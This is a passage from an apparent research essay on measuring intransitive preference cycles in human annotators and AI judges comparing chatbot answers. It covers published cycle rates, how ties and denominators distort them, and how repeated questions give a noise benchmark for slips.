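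Even if this succeeded, two gaps would remain between the test result and an individual cycle rate. First, preferences can misfit the scores without being intransitive, as in the earlier example with 73%, 73% and 75%. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* splits preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Any cyclic part causes misfit, but the preferences form a cycle only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores can explain.

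A population's preferences can also differ from those of its members. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, showing each model every pair many times. In nearly all cases, they rejected the idea that the answers came from a single ordering plus random noise, and differences in wording or presentation order did not explain this. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the answers better. For the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of orderings ranged from about 1 to almost 5 across models, and was 2.6 for human respondents.

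So a model's answers can form cycles because it switches between orderings. But Chawla and colleagues assumed that every component of the mixture was an ordering, and Birnbaum's imaginary people show that cyclic components could produce similar percentages. A good fit therefore means that switching between orderings could explain the answers, but it doesn't rule out cyclic components.

Sun and colleagues note that developers typically compare each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. If every prompt has one pair, the comparison graph consists of separate lines, each joining two responses. NVIDIA's dataset has 40,476 of these lines. Scores can always be assigned to fit a single comparison, so the total disagreement between scores and comparisons is zero, even if the underlying preferences are cyclic.

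Developers do pool such data when they train a reward model. This requires assuming that one function of the text, usually a fairly smooth one, can supply all the scores. If the reward model then fits badly, the function may be too simple. For example, people may prefer the longer answer to a question about drug interactions and the shorter reply to "good morning". A reward model that uses only length could not fit both choices, although nobody's preferences are cyclic. With one pair per prompt, suitable scores always exist, and a model flexible enough to score each response individually would fit every choice perfectly. A poor fit can therefore only come from the limits of the reward model, or from disagreement and noise in the answers to a pair.

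Comparing responses across prompts would connect the graph. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting reward-model training to pairs from the same prompt. But the change matters for measuring cycles, because comparing an answer about ibuprofen with one about tax returns is a different task from comparing two answers about ibuprofen.

Random assignment makes it possible to learn something about individual cycles from a single comparison per person and prompt. Suppose chatbots A, B and C can all answer every prompt, and the developer shows each annotator the answers of two of them, chosen at random. The limits derived above then apply to combinations of annotator and prompt. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time, S is 2.7, and at least 70% of these combinations must be cyclic.

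Results that lopsided would be very surprising. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 40% of the time, S is 1.6, and anywhere from 0% to 80% of the combinations may be cyclic. Even a majority cycle among the chatbots might only mean that A does best on medical questions, B on programming, and C on poetry.

### Formats that cannot record a cycle

Some datasets cannot show a cycle even though the same annotator judged all of several responses to each prompt. This happens when the annotator ranked or rated the responses, because pairs built from a ranking or from one set of scores are always transitive.

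If the developer asks the annotator with the ibuprofen question to grade each answer overall, she might add up the qualities, and the developer would record three ties. If the developer asks her for a ranking, she has to put one answer first and overrule one of her own pairwise choices. She can't report the cycle in either format, so a cycle rate of zero in such data is no evidence that her preferences are transitive.

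Averaging ratings over several annotators cannot create a cycle either, since the averages are also numbers and can be put in order. But if each annotator votes on each pair according to her ratings, the majority may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, as happened with the five scoring models.

Sorting procedures are harder to recognise because the annotator does compare two responses at a time. In quicksort, for example, she compares one response, the pivot, with all the others, which divides them into those that beat it and those that lost to it. The procedure then sorts each group in the same way and never compares a response from one group with a response from the other. Suppose A beats the pivot and the pivot beats C. A preference for C over A would complete a cycle, but the procedure places A above C without asking her to compare them.

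Quicksort closes a triad only when it compares two responses that both beat the pivot or both lost to it. A cycle would require one response to beat the pivot and the other to lose to it, so the third comparison cannot produce a cycle whichever way it goes. The dataset then contains real pairwise judgements and closed triads from one annotator, but its cycle rate is zero whatever the annotator prefers.

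## Cycle rates reported so far

Nearly all published cycle rates for chatbot answers and similar texts come from AI judges. An AI judge can compare every pair of answers to a prompt at little cost, so all three comparisons are available for every triad. Human comparisons cost more, and the big public collections of them are published without cycle rates for individual annotators. Such a rate may have been calculated for a smaller project, but there is no established figure for how often one person's choices among chatbot answers form a cycle.

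### What the human datasets contain

The LFQA-HP-1M dataset contains 1.3 million human comparisons for about 300,000 questions, but Jahan and colleagues, who compiled it, tested only AI judges for transitivity. Testing the human comparisons would reveal very little, because at least 95% of them come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts in which nobody compared two answers directly. That collection treats comment A as preferred to comment B if A has the higher score despite appearing later, so its preferences can't form a cycle even if the voters' own preferences did.

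The research company Prolific runs HUMAINE, an ongoing study in which members of the public in the UK and US talk to two anonymous chatbots and pick a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, cast by 23,707 people up to June 2026, or about two votes per person. Participants choose their own topics and start new conversations for each comparison, so three votes from one person do not compare the same three responses.

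A looser test would look for people who happened to compare chatbots A and B, B and C, and A and C on different occasions, but there can't be many of them. If the pairs are random, three votes among 51 models form such a triangle about once in 16,500 cases. Only 2,386 participants had made five or more comparisons, and if each had made exactly five, they would produce one or two triangles in total.

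HUMAINE is more informative about whether people judge in a way that could lead to cycles. Participants also compared the chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics. In about 17% of decisive votes, they preferred the losing chatbot on at least one of these qualities. In another 41%, they preferred the winner on some qualities and rated the two chatbots as tied on the rest. The deciding quality therefore changes from vote to vote, as it did for the annotator with the ibuprofen question. However, Prolific found that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the ratings, which suggests that people mostly form one overall impression that influences their other ratings. An overall impression works much like a score, which makes cycles less likely.

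*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million preference pairs gathered from public sources and cleaned using both human and AI judgement. It argues that cycles typically arise from near ties between answers that differ in style but hardly in substance, from subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and from conflicts between groups of annotators. About a quarter of the pairs are subjective, and about a quarter are at least moderately controversial. The paper says that cycles cluster in this part of the data, but gives no cycle rate.

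A cycle rate would have to be computed from the labels as they were before cleaning. In the last stage of cleaning, which covered most of the pairs, the team kept labels that agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified comparisons and reversed those that didn't. That model gives each response a single score, so labels that agree with it can't form a cycle.

Researchers often test AI judges against smaller sets of human votes, some of which are more useful than others for measuring cycles. The human annotations for AlpacaEval, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, cover about 650 questions with four annotators each, but there are only two responses per question and therefore no triads. MT-Bench, another chatbot test, has six responses to each of 160 prompts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used human votes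 on 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs, so many triads must have votes on all three pairs, though not necessarily from the same person. Sorting the votes by expert would show how many triads have all three votes from one expert, and how many of those are cycles. OpenAI's summarisation data, in which annotators chose between summaries of the same Reddit post, would allow a similar check wherever one annotator compared all three pairs in a set of three summaries.

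### Transitivity as a check on annotators

The idea of measuring individual annotators this way is not new. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed it as a test of whether annotators are consistent with themselves, though without collecting any data. The usual test is to repeat some questions later, which takes time and may catch people when they are tired or careless. Amidei suggests asking for all three pairs in a triad during the normal session and counting how often the answers are transitive. A standard formula, kappa, then corrects for luck:

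K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of the annotator's triads that are transitive, and P(E) is the share that random answers would produce. K is 1 for a perfectly transitive annotator and 0 for one at chance level. If ties are not allowed, P(E) is 0.75 and the formula simplifies to K = 1 − 4c, where c is the cycle rate, so a cycle rate of 5% gives a K of 0.8.

Amidei considers forced choices unsuitable because their chance level is so high, at 0.75, and prefers to allow ties, which lowers it to 13/27, or 0.48. But 0.48 is only right for an annotator who calls a tie on a third of all pairs. If an annotator answers at random and calls a tie on just 10%, about 67% of the triads will be transitive, which gives a K of 0.36 even though the answers are random. Calculating P(E) from each annotator's actual share of ties would fix this. Forced choices don't have this problem, and their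 high chance level only means that it takes more triads to tell a careful annotator from a random one.

A similar difference in chance levels may affect one of the few human results on transitivity. Hui and Berberich (2017) studied crowdsourced judgements of search results and concluded that preferences were transitive across annotators when ties were ruled out, but not when ties were allowed. Amidei points out that random answers would also look more transitive without ties. Hui and Berberich's result also concerns choices pooled from several people.

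Amidei's own reservation about the method matters more for chatbot data. A cycle suggests that annotators are inconsistent if they were asked to pick the more grammatical sentence. But if they were asked to pick the better sentence overall, they may look at grammar in one pair and fluency in the next, so a cycle need not be a sign of instability. Chatbot comparisons usually ask for overall quality, so a developer who dismissed annotators because of their cycle rates might lose some who were following the instructions.

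The paper also proposes saving money by having software skip any pair whose answer follows from earlier ones, once a sample has shown that annotators are transitive. Someone who chose A over B and B over C would never be asked to compare A and C. As with quicksort, the resulting data would contain no cycles whatever the annotators' preferences, so a cycle rate of zero would not be evidence that they are transitive.

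### Figures that look like human cycle rates

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested four methods of ranking chatbots on 244,978 human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. They looked at triples in which chatbot A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C, and checked whether the final ranking put them in the order A, B, C. A Bradley-Terry ranking did so for 77.29% of these triples. This figure measures how often the ranking kept that order, not how often the human votes were free of cycles.

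The remaining 22.71% were not necessarily cycles. Elo, a rating system from chess, preserved only 68.24% of the triples in the same votes, and a method based on random walks preserved 51.38%, but the number of cycles in the votes doesn't depend on the ranking method. A ranking can also fail to preserve a triple that contains no cycle, because each chatbot's position depends on all its results and may go against the majority in a particular pair.

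Daynauth and colleagues counted cycles separately and found 393 among the 57 chatbots. Those chatbots form 29,260 triads, so about 1.3% were cycles if every pair was compared, and somewhat more if some pairs were not. In a smaller dataset with 11 chatbots and 2,858 votes, 19 of 165 triads were cycles, or 11.5%. All of these are majority cycles, and some in the smaller dataset may be due to a lack of votes, since it has about 52 per pair. If 55% of people prefer one chatbot, the other will still get a majority of 52 votes about one time in five.

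Random majorities would produce far more cycles than this (about 41 in the smaller dataset), so Daynauth and colleagues conclude that poor judges did not cause the inconsistencies. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the majorities were not random. A majority of 150 voters can be very stable even if many of them were careless, and no voter needs to have seen all three pairs.

The other misleading figures come from data that researchers made cyclic on purpose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests whether a model designed to represent cycles can learn them, which requires plenty of examples. The source was UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate AI-generated ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The procedure was roughly as follows:

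1. Take a prompt with at least three rated responses.
2. Pick a criterion for each pair, such as honesty for A and B but helpfulness for B and C.
3. Let the response with the higher rating on that criterion win the pair.
4. Keep the responses if the results form a cycle.

This produced four datasets with 216 to 363 examples each. The researchers chose the criteria and kept only the examples that formed cycles, so the cycle rate is 100% by construction. It doesn't measure how often a human or AI would switch criteria unprompted, as the annotator with the ibuprofen question did between pairs because of what struck her about the answers.

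### Rates for AI judges

Published cycle rates for AI judges range from 2% to 68%, but the studies count different things. The table converts the rates to a share of triads where possible.

| Source | Judge | Responses per prompt | Published figure | Share of what | As a share of triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 or more | 4.7% | Triads or chains | 1.6% to 4.7% |
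| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 3 or more | 12.2% | Triads or chains | 4.4% to 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 3 or more | 15.3% | Triads or chains | 5.7% to 15.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | Prompts | About 1.3% to 2.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | Prompts | About 2.1% to 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 | 2.0% | Triads or chains | 0.7% to 2.0% |
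| Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR* | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | 67.96% | Responses | Not convertible |

Liu and colleagues counted the prompts in RewardBench 2 that had at least one cycle. Each prompt has four responses, so the share of triads that are cyclic is between a quarter and a half of the published share of prompts. This range is approximate because about 8% of the comparisons were ties.

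The 2.0% figure comes from 1,000 prompts in Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each pair of responses in both orders on a five-step scale. They averaged the probabilities it gave to the steps and used the mean to decide the winner. Seven responses form 35 triads, so if 2.0% is a share of triads, it corresponds to about 700 cycles among 35,000 triads.

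*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in tests based on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It counts a violation when the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. The violation rate was 10.8% for overall quality and 8.5% for instruction following. These appear to be shares of chains, which would make the equivalent triad rates about 3.9% and 3.0%, but they may already be shares of triads. Instruction following may have produced fewer cycles because the judge had fewer qualities to switch between, but two figures for one model are weak evidence.

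After conversion, most of the rates are in the low single digits, close to the 0.8% for JEV and the 0.8% to 4.1% that Gupta and Kumar found for summaries. The choice of denominator therefore explains much of the spread, and nearly all of the gap between Qwen2.5-Max and the rest may come from how its rate is calculated.

### Why one figure is 68%

Yu and colleagues treat the seven responses to a question as points, with an arrow for every preference. They then group all responses that can be reached from each other by following the arrows. If the preferences form a ranking, each response is in its own group. A group of three or more counts as non-transitive unless all its members tie with one another. They report the share of responses that belong to non-transitive groups. For Qwen2.5-Max, this share ranged from 64% to 75% across five sets of AlpacaEval questions, averaging 67.96%.

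A single inconsistent preference can put every response in the same group. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. Following its preferences from the top of the ranking leads to the worst response and then back to the best, so each response connects to all the others. The measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triads are cycles.

Ties can have this effect even when there are no cycles. Yu and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, recorded a tie if the answers disagreed, and drew arrows in both directions for each tie. Suppose a judge ties every response with its neighbours in the ranking, which makes six ties among 21 pairs, and otherwise always prefers the higher-ranked response. The arrows again connect all seven responses, so the measure is 100% even though the cycle rate is zero.

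A judge that flipped a coin each time would score above 99% on this scale, and one that always chose the first response it saw would score 0%, because it would tie every pair. So Qwen2.5-Max's 68% means that its preferences often don't form a clean ranking, not that two thirds of triads are cycles.

### Ties, order and the choice of judge

More ties can raise or lower the reported cycle rate, depending on how a study's graphs represent them. When Yu and colleagues changed the instructions to let Qwen2.5-Max call a tie, its average rate rose from 68% to 77%. When Liu and colleagues encouraged ties, Qwen3-32B's rate fell from about 6% to 2.3%. Yu and colleagues connect tied responses in both directions, which makes large groups more likely, while Liu and colleagues leave them unconnected. Changing the instructions shifted Qwen3-32B's rate by more than the difference between the rates for GPT-5.2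 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so ranking judges by cycle rate is only meaningful if they all had the same instructions.

GPT-4o appears twice in the table, with 4.7% and 2.0%. If the first figure is a share of chains and the second a share of triads, the triad rates are nearly equal, at 1.6% and 2.0%. If both are shares of triads, GPT-4o's cycle rate on Nectar was less than half the other rate. Averaging over both presentation orders may have lowered the rate on Nectar, as it did for GPT-4-Turbo. Jahan and colleagues do not specify the presentation order for their transitivity test. If the order stays the same, taking the majority of three answers does little to correct a preference for the first position.

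All three judges in that study had the same task, so denominators can't explain the differences in their rates. Gemini-2.5-flash's rate was more than three times GPT-4o's. Sensitivity to answer order may be part of the reason. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers in a separate test, GPT-4o's agreement with the human choices changed by only half a percentage point, while the other two judges' agreement fell by about two points each. This evidence is indirect, because a judge could change many of its choices and still have nearly the same overall agreement.

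Weaker judges often have higher rates of intransitivity, but not always. On the measure used by Yu and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82%, compared with 68% for the much larger Qwen2.5-Max. Whether GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo had the higher rate depended on how Xu and colleagues counted ties. A weak judge may have no clear preference in many pairs, and whether this shows up as intransitivity depends on how the researchers handle those pairs.

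### How similar responses raise the rate

The responses matter as well as the judge. Xu and colleagues found more non-transitivity when they compared chatbots of similar strength than when the chatbots were far apart. There is a simple reason to expect this even from a judge with perfectly consistent underlying scores. Suppose three responses are evenly spaced, and the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

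| Gap between neighbouring scores | Chance that the better neighbour wins | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

A cycle requires at least one choice that goes against the scores, and such choices are common only when the scores are close. The same judge could therefore have a cycle rate of 13% on a dataset of closely matched responses and less than 1% on another dataset. Anyone comparing two rates should first check how closely matched the responses were, for example by looking at how often repeated judgements of the same pair agree.

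Two responses can be equally good because they are nearly identical or because each is better at something different. Yu and colleagues suggest that both situations lead to intransitivity. A judge that has to choose between near-identical responses can only guess. Yu and colleagues compare such responses to neighbouring shades between yellow and orange, which people struggle to tell apart even though the ends of the range are clearly different.

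Yu and colleagues imagine three responses that differ in style, one the most rigorous, one the richest and one the most vivid. If each beats a different one of the others on two of these three qualities, a judge who prefers the response that wins on more qualities will form a cycle without guessing. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how many of Qwen2.5-Max's violations belong to each type. The distinction matters to developers because a guess between two near-identical answers has little effect on what the user receives, whereas a choice between rigour and vividness may affect it a great deal.

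Close comparisons also seem to be getting more common. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided by surface features, such as length or flattery, has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, and attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance. If that is right, cycle rates measured on older, less evenly matched chatbots may underestimate the rates for current ones.

### What AI rates suggest about people

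Qwen2.5-Max agreed with the human annotations in AlpacaEval 68.9% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with one another 65.7% of the time. One could argue that because an AI judge can match people about as well as they match each other, its cycle rate might be a fair guide to theirs.

We can infer little about how often a judge's choices form cycles from how often it agrees with people. The three judges tested by Jahan and colleagues matched human choices at similar rates, between 68.3% and 69.4%, but their violation rates were 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3%. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small judge on Qwen2.5-Max's preferences, once with all of them and once after removing about 20% that broke transitivity. The filtering lowered the average share of responses in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5% but raised agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage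 points.

Cycle rates from AI judges are more useful for predicting what will change human rates than for predicting their level. People also find it harder to choose between closely matched answers, so we should expect more cycles among those answers. How ties are treated will also affect human rates, as will the order of presentation if people favour one side of the screen. Before paying human judges, a researcher can test different rules on an AI judge and check, for example, whether a planned measure gives 100% to a judge with no cycles.

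Human cycle rates could plausibly be higher or lower than those of AI judges. An AI judge normally starts each comparison afresh, and its cycles may come from quirks such as a bias towards one position or, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, from several competing orderings within the model. A person who has just chosen A over B and B over C may remember both choices and pick A over C to be consistent, which would lower the human rate. But people also get tired, lose track of a long response or click the wrong button, which would raise it.

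## Repeated questions and cycles produced by slips

Some recorded cycles come from slips, which are answers that differ from the annotator's own preference at that moment. She may click the wrong button, misread a sentence, or forget the first response by the time she finishes the second. To interpret a human cycle rate of, say, 10%, we need a noise benchmark, which is the rate of cycles that slips alone would produce in annotators with transitive preferences. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the same person the same question twice.

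### From slips to a benchmark

Suppose an annotator ranks A over B over C. She slips with probability e1 when comparing A with B, e2 when comparing B with C, and e3 when comparing A with C. A slip in one comparison does not make a slip in another more likely. Her answers can then form a cycle in two ways:

- She answers the first two comparisons correctly and slips on A and C. The probability is (1 − e1)(1 − e2)e3.
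- She slips on both of the first two and answers A and C correctly, which gives the reverse cycle. The probability is e1e2(1 − e3).

Adding the two gives

noise benchmark = (1 − e1)(1 − e2)e3 + e1e2(1 − e3)

Every other combination of slips produces a wrong ranking. For example, if she slips only on A and B, her answers rank B first, A second and C third. If she has a 20% chance of slipping on each pair, 49% of triads contain at least one slip, but only 16% are cycles.

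If all three slip probabilities equal e, the formula simplifies to e(1 − e). If she sees one of the pairs again, her two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). The noise benchmark is therefore half the rate at which repeated answers disagree.

The formula for disagreement comes from *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), a study of choices between gambles. If people slip 10% of the time, they reverse their answer to a repeated question 18% of the time, and slips alone should produce cycles in 9% of triads. The disagreement rate depends only on how often the annotator slips, not on which response they prefer, so it measures slips equally well in someone whose preferences really are cyclic.

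### Seventy-five repeated comparisons

In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small test of this kind on chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The model had used personal information about the participant in only one of them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

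| First preference | Same response preferred again | Repeat agreement | 95% interval | Noise benchmark, equal slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% | 21% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% | 13% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% | 16% |

Overall, 32% of the repeated answers disagreed. A 20% chance of a slip on every answer would explain this, and would also turn 16% of triads into cycles even if no preferences were intransitive. A human cycle rate of 16% under these conditions would therefore not be evidence of cyclic preferences, even though it would be higher than most of the rates for AI judges. The study cannot provide a human rate for comparison, because each question had only two answers to compare.

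With only 75 comparisons, the benchmark could plausibly be from 11% to 22%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the comparisons as independent when they come from only ten people. A correlation of just 0.1 between answers from the same person would increase the margin of error by more than a quarter. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

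The benchmark may also be too high because participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may be ties rather than reversals. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If the repeats had a similar share, about 13 of the 24 changes would be ties and 11 would be reversals. If forced to choose, participants would have guessed in the 13 tied cases and reversed about half of them, which would bring the benchmark down to about 12%.

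Repeat agreement is lower than the share of answers that match the annotator's preference, because either of the two answers can be a slip. A reward model can therefore have room to improve even when its accuracy is close to repeat agreement. The paper describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. If slips explain all the disagreement, about 15% of people's answers on these comparisons were slips, and a model that always predicted their real preference would match about 85% of their answers.

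### Other evidence on repeat agreement

*Consistency is Key*, by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, systematically reviewed language research and found that studies rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Several studies from 2026 do include repeated judgements, but most of them did not ask for a choice between two responses.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, provides the closest comparison. One annotator happened to receive a conversation they had taken part in weeks earlier, and tried to reproduce their original judgements. They matched 60% of their pairwise choices, which is close to the 68% in the memory study, but the figure comes from one person judging one conversation.

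For *DRACULA* (2026), 18 people chose again which actions an AI research assistant should take on four of their earlier queries. Their average agreement with their first selections was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match, but individual scores varied widely, from 0.43 to 0.95. Some changes had good reasons. One person first asked for a definition of fall detection because it suited their audience, then dropped it because they already knew what a fall was. This was a change of preference rather than a slip, because they had gone from thinking about sharing the report to thinking about reading it.

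*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much more consistent repeat judgments from annotators who rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But this is an easy standard to meet, since ratings by two different annotators also met it in 78% to 84% of cases. A choice between A and B also has no equivalent of a one-point difference, because any change is a reversal.

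Repeat agreement depends on the task, the annotators and how closely matched the responses are, so there is no standard figure a developer could use. The repeats therefore need to come from the same annotation project as the triads.

### When slips are not equally likely

Halving the disagreement rate gives the right benchmark only if the annotator is equally likely to slip on all three pairs in a triad. Often she isn't, because A and C are at opposite ends of her ranking and are usually easier to tell apart than A and B or B and C. The table compares this shortcut with the full formula.

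| Slips on A–B, B–C and A–C | Average repeat disagreement | Shortcut | True benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 32% | 16% | 16% |
| 20%, 20%, 5% | 24.5% | 12% | 7% |
| 10%, 10%, 30% | 26% | 13% | 25% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 33% | 17% | 25% |

A cycle rate below the shortcut's figure does not rule out sincere cycles. In the second row, the shortcut gives 12%. Suppose the developer finds a rate of 10%. Slips explain only 7%, so sincere cycles must account for the other three percentage points. Slips also hide some sincere cycles. At these slip rates, a sincere cycle shows up as a cycle only 61% of the time, so the three extra points mean that between 5% and 6% of triads are sincere cycles.

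The shortcut's estimate can also be too low. The third row comes from an example by Birnbaum in which a person always ranks A over B over C but slips most often on A and C. Her choice percentages match those of the second adviser discussed earlier, whose answers had to include some individual cycles. A quarter of her triads are cycles, all due to slips. The limits derived earlier from such percentages therefore apply to people's recorded answers, and a violation does not prove that their preferences are intransitive.

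The last row shows why position in the ranking is an unreliable guide to how hard two items are to compare. Birnbaum describes someone who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Rome with an extra dollar is obviously better than Rome alone, but the person still cannot decide between it and Paris. The equivalent for chatbots would be two answers that are identical except for a typo in one, and a third that takes a different approach. The two similar answers are next to each other in the ranking and very easy to compare, while both comparisons with the third answer are close to guesses.

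It is more accurate to estimate slips separately for easy and hard pairs. A disagreement rate d corresponds to a slip probability of

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

In the memory study, this gives slip rates of 29% for slight preferences and 15% for strong ones. In a triad where A–B and B–C are slight preferences and A–C is a strong one, the full formula gives a benchmark of 15%, and the shortcut gives 18%. A recorded cycle doesn't show which response was really first and which was last, so the developer has to sort the pairs by some other sign of difficulty, such as the stated strength of preference or the amount of disagreement among other annotators.

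Differences in slip rate between annotators cause less trouble. If half the annotators never slip and the other half slip 30% of the time on every pair, the average disagreement is 21% and the average benchmark is exactly half that, 10.5%. This ratio holds as long as each annotator's share of the repeats equals their share of the triads.

### When slips come in bursts

The formula also assumes that slips are independent, but a tired or upset annotator may make several in a row. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference labels may partly reflect the annotator's state, such as sustained stress, and not only the responses.

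We can use a simple model of attention from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, to see how bursts affect the benchmark. In this model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. Suppose she flips a coin 40% of the time and otherwise never slips. Half of her coin flips match her preference, so her slip rate is 20%. If her attention varies independently from one question to the next, 16% of her triads will be cycles, as before.

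Now suppose her attention lapses for whole stretches, so that she judges all three pairs in a triad either carefully or by coin flip. Only the coin-flip triads can be cycles, and a quarter of them are, so 10% of all triads are cycles. If she answers the repeats on another day, when her attention may be different, they disagree with the originals 32% of the time and give a benchmark of 16%. If she answers them during the same stretch as the originals, they disagree 20% of the time and give the correct benchmark of 10%. This is one reason to place repeats close to the triads they are compared with.

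### How to repeat a question

The same annotator has to answer both times, because a second person who disagrees with the first may have different tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues also recommend checking annotators against themselves, since preference data usually have no correct answers for an expert to check against.

The earlier answer should be hidden, because people are willing to go along with a choice they are told is theirs. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Some participants who missed the swap justified the response they had rejected. Others did not report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without realising.

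A study that shows people their earlier answer tests whether they still endorse it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 people said that a description they had written about 22 months earlier still represented how they wanted an AI to behave. This is useful evidence that people's general principles are stable, but agreeing with a description in front of them is much easier than making the same 75 choices again.

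The gap between the two answers should be long enough that the annotator is unlikely to repeat her first answer from memory, but short enough that her preference is unlikely to have changed. Birnbaum's experiment shows that preferences can change gradually. Each of 22 people faced the same choices between gambles 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, reversals tended to become more common as the gap between sessions grew, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed during the experiment. Birnbaum therefore treats reversals within a short session as slips, and allows for changed preferences between sessions.

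Chatbot users can also change their minds because they find out whether the advice works. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants frequently revised their ratings of a response after acting on it, especially for accuracy and relevance. An annotator who judges the answers about ibuprofen and then asks a pharmacist might judge them differently afterward, without having slipped either time.

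*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 20 other comparisons between the original and the repeat, and preferably a different session. The 20-comparison minimum is a reasonable starting point. Using a different session reduces the risk of recall but gives preferences more time to change. For a noise benchmark, it makes more sense to match the gap to the time over which annotators judge each triad. If they judge all three pairs within an hour, the repeats should fall within about an hour too. If the three comparisons are spread over a week, changes of mind can also produce cycles, and a developer who wants to separate these from slips needs some repeats after an hour and others after a week. Repeating a whole triad also shows whether the same cycle comes back.

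Finally, the two responses should swap sides when a pair is repeated. The table shows the effects of swapping sides, of the annotator remembering her earlier answers, and of her changing her mind. In every row, her true slip rate in the original triads is 10%, so the true benchmark is 9%. In the last two rows, all her slips come from a habit of choosing the response on the left in the same 20% of pairs every time.

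| What happens | Repeat disagreement | Estimated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 18% | 9% |
| She remembers and repeats 30% of her answers | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| She has changed her mind about 10% of the pairs | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| She favours the left, and the sides stay the same | 0% | 0% |
| She favours the left, and the sides are swapped | 20% | 10% |

If annotators remember their earlier answers, the benchmark will be too low, and some cycles caused by slips will look sincere. Real changes of mind between repeats make it too high, which hides sincere cycles. If only 10% of preferences had changed during the three days of the memory study, correcting for this would lower the benchmark for slips from 16% to about 14%. Side bias also makes the benchmark too low if the responses stay on the same sides, because the annotator repeats the bias along with the answer. Swapping the sides exposes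 the bias and leaves the estimate only slightly too high.

On average, human annotators seem to have little side bias. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tested for a preference for the first or second response and found none. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while the AI judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. But an average of 50% could also result from some people favouring the left and others the right, so swapping the sides for each annotator is still worthwhile.

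Swapping the order of the two responses is essential when repeating a question to an AI judge, because a judge that always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer to an identical prompt, however arbitrary that answer was. In the memory study, GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders and chose the same response both times in 77.7% of cases.

### When there is no preference to slip from

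So far, we have treated every slip as a departure from a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no preference or make one up on the spot. An annotator with no preference between three responses might choose at random, which has the same effect as a slip rate of 50% and gives a benchmark of 25%. Repeat agreement close to 50% therefore does not show that an annotator was careless, since she may have compared the responses carefully and had no preference between them.

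They propose several checks to tell these situations apart, each of which needs data that ordinary preference datasets rarely contain:

| Check | Data needed | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | The same items, repeated across sessions | No real preference |
| Stability across wordings | Equivalent items in different words | A preference made up on the spot |
| Stability across orders | Randomised presentation order | Answers given with little effort |
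| Shared interpretation | Information about annotators and several items for each concept | People understand the question differently |

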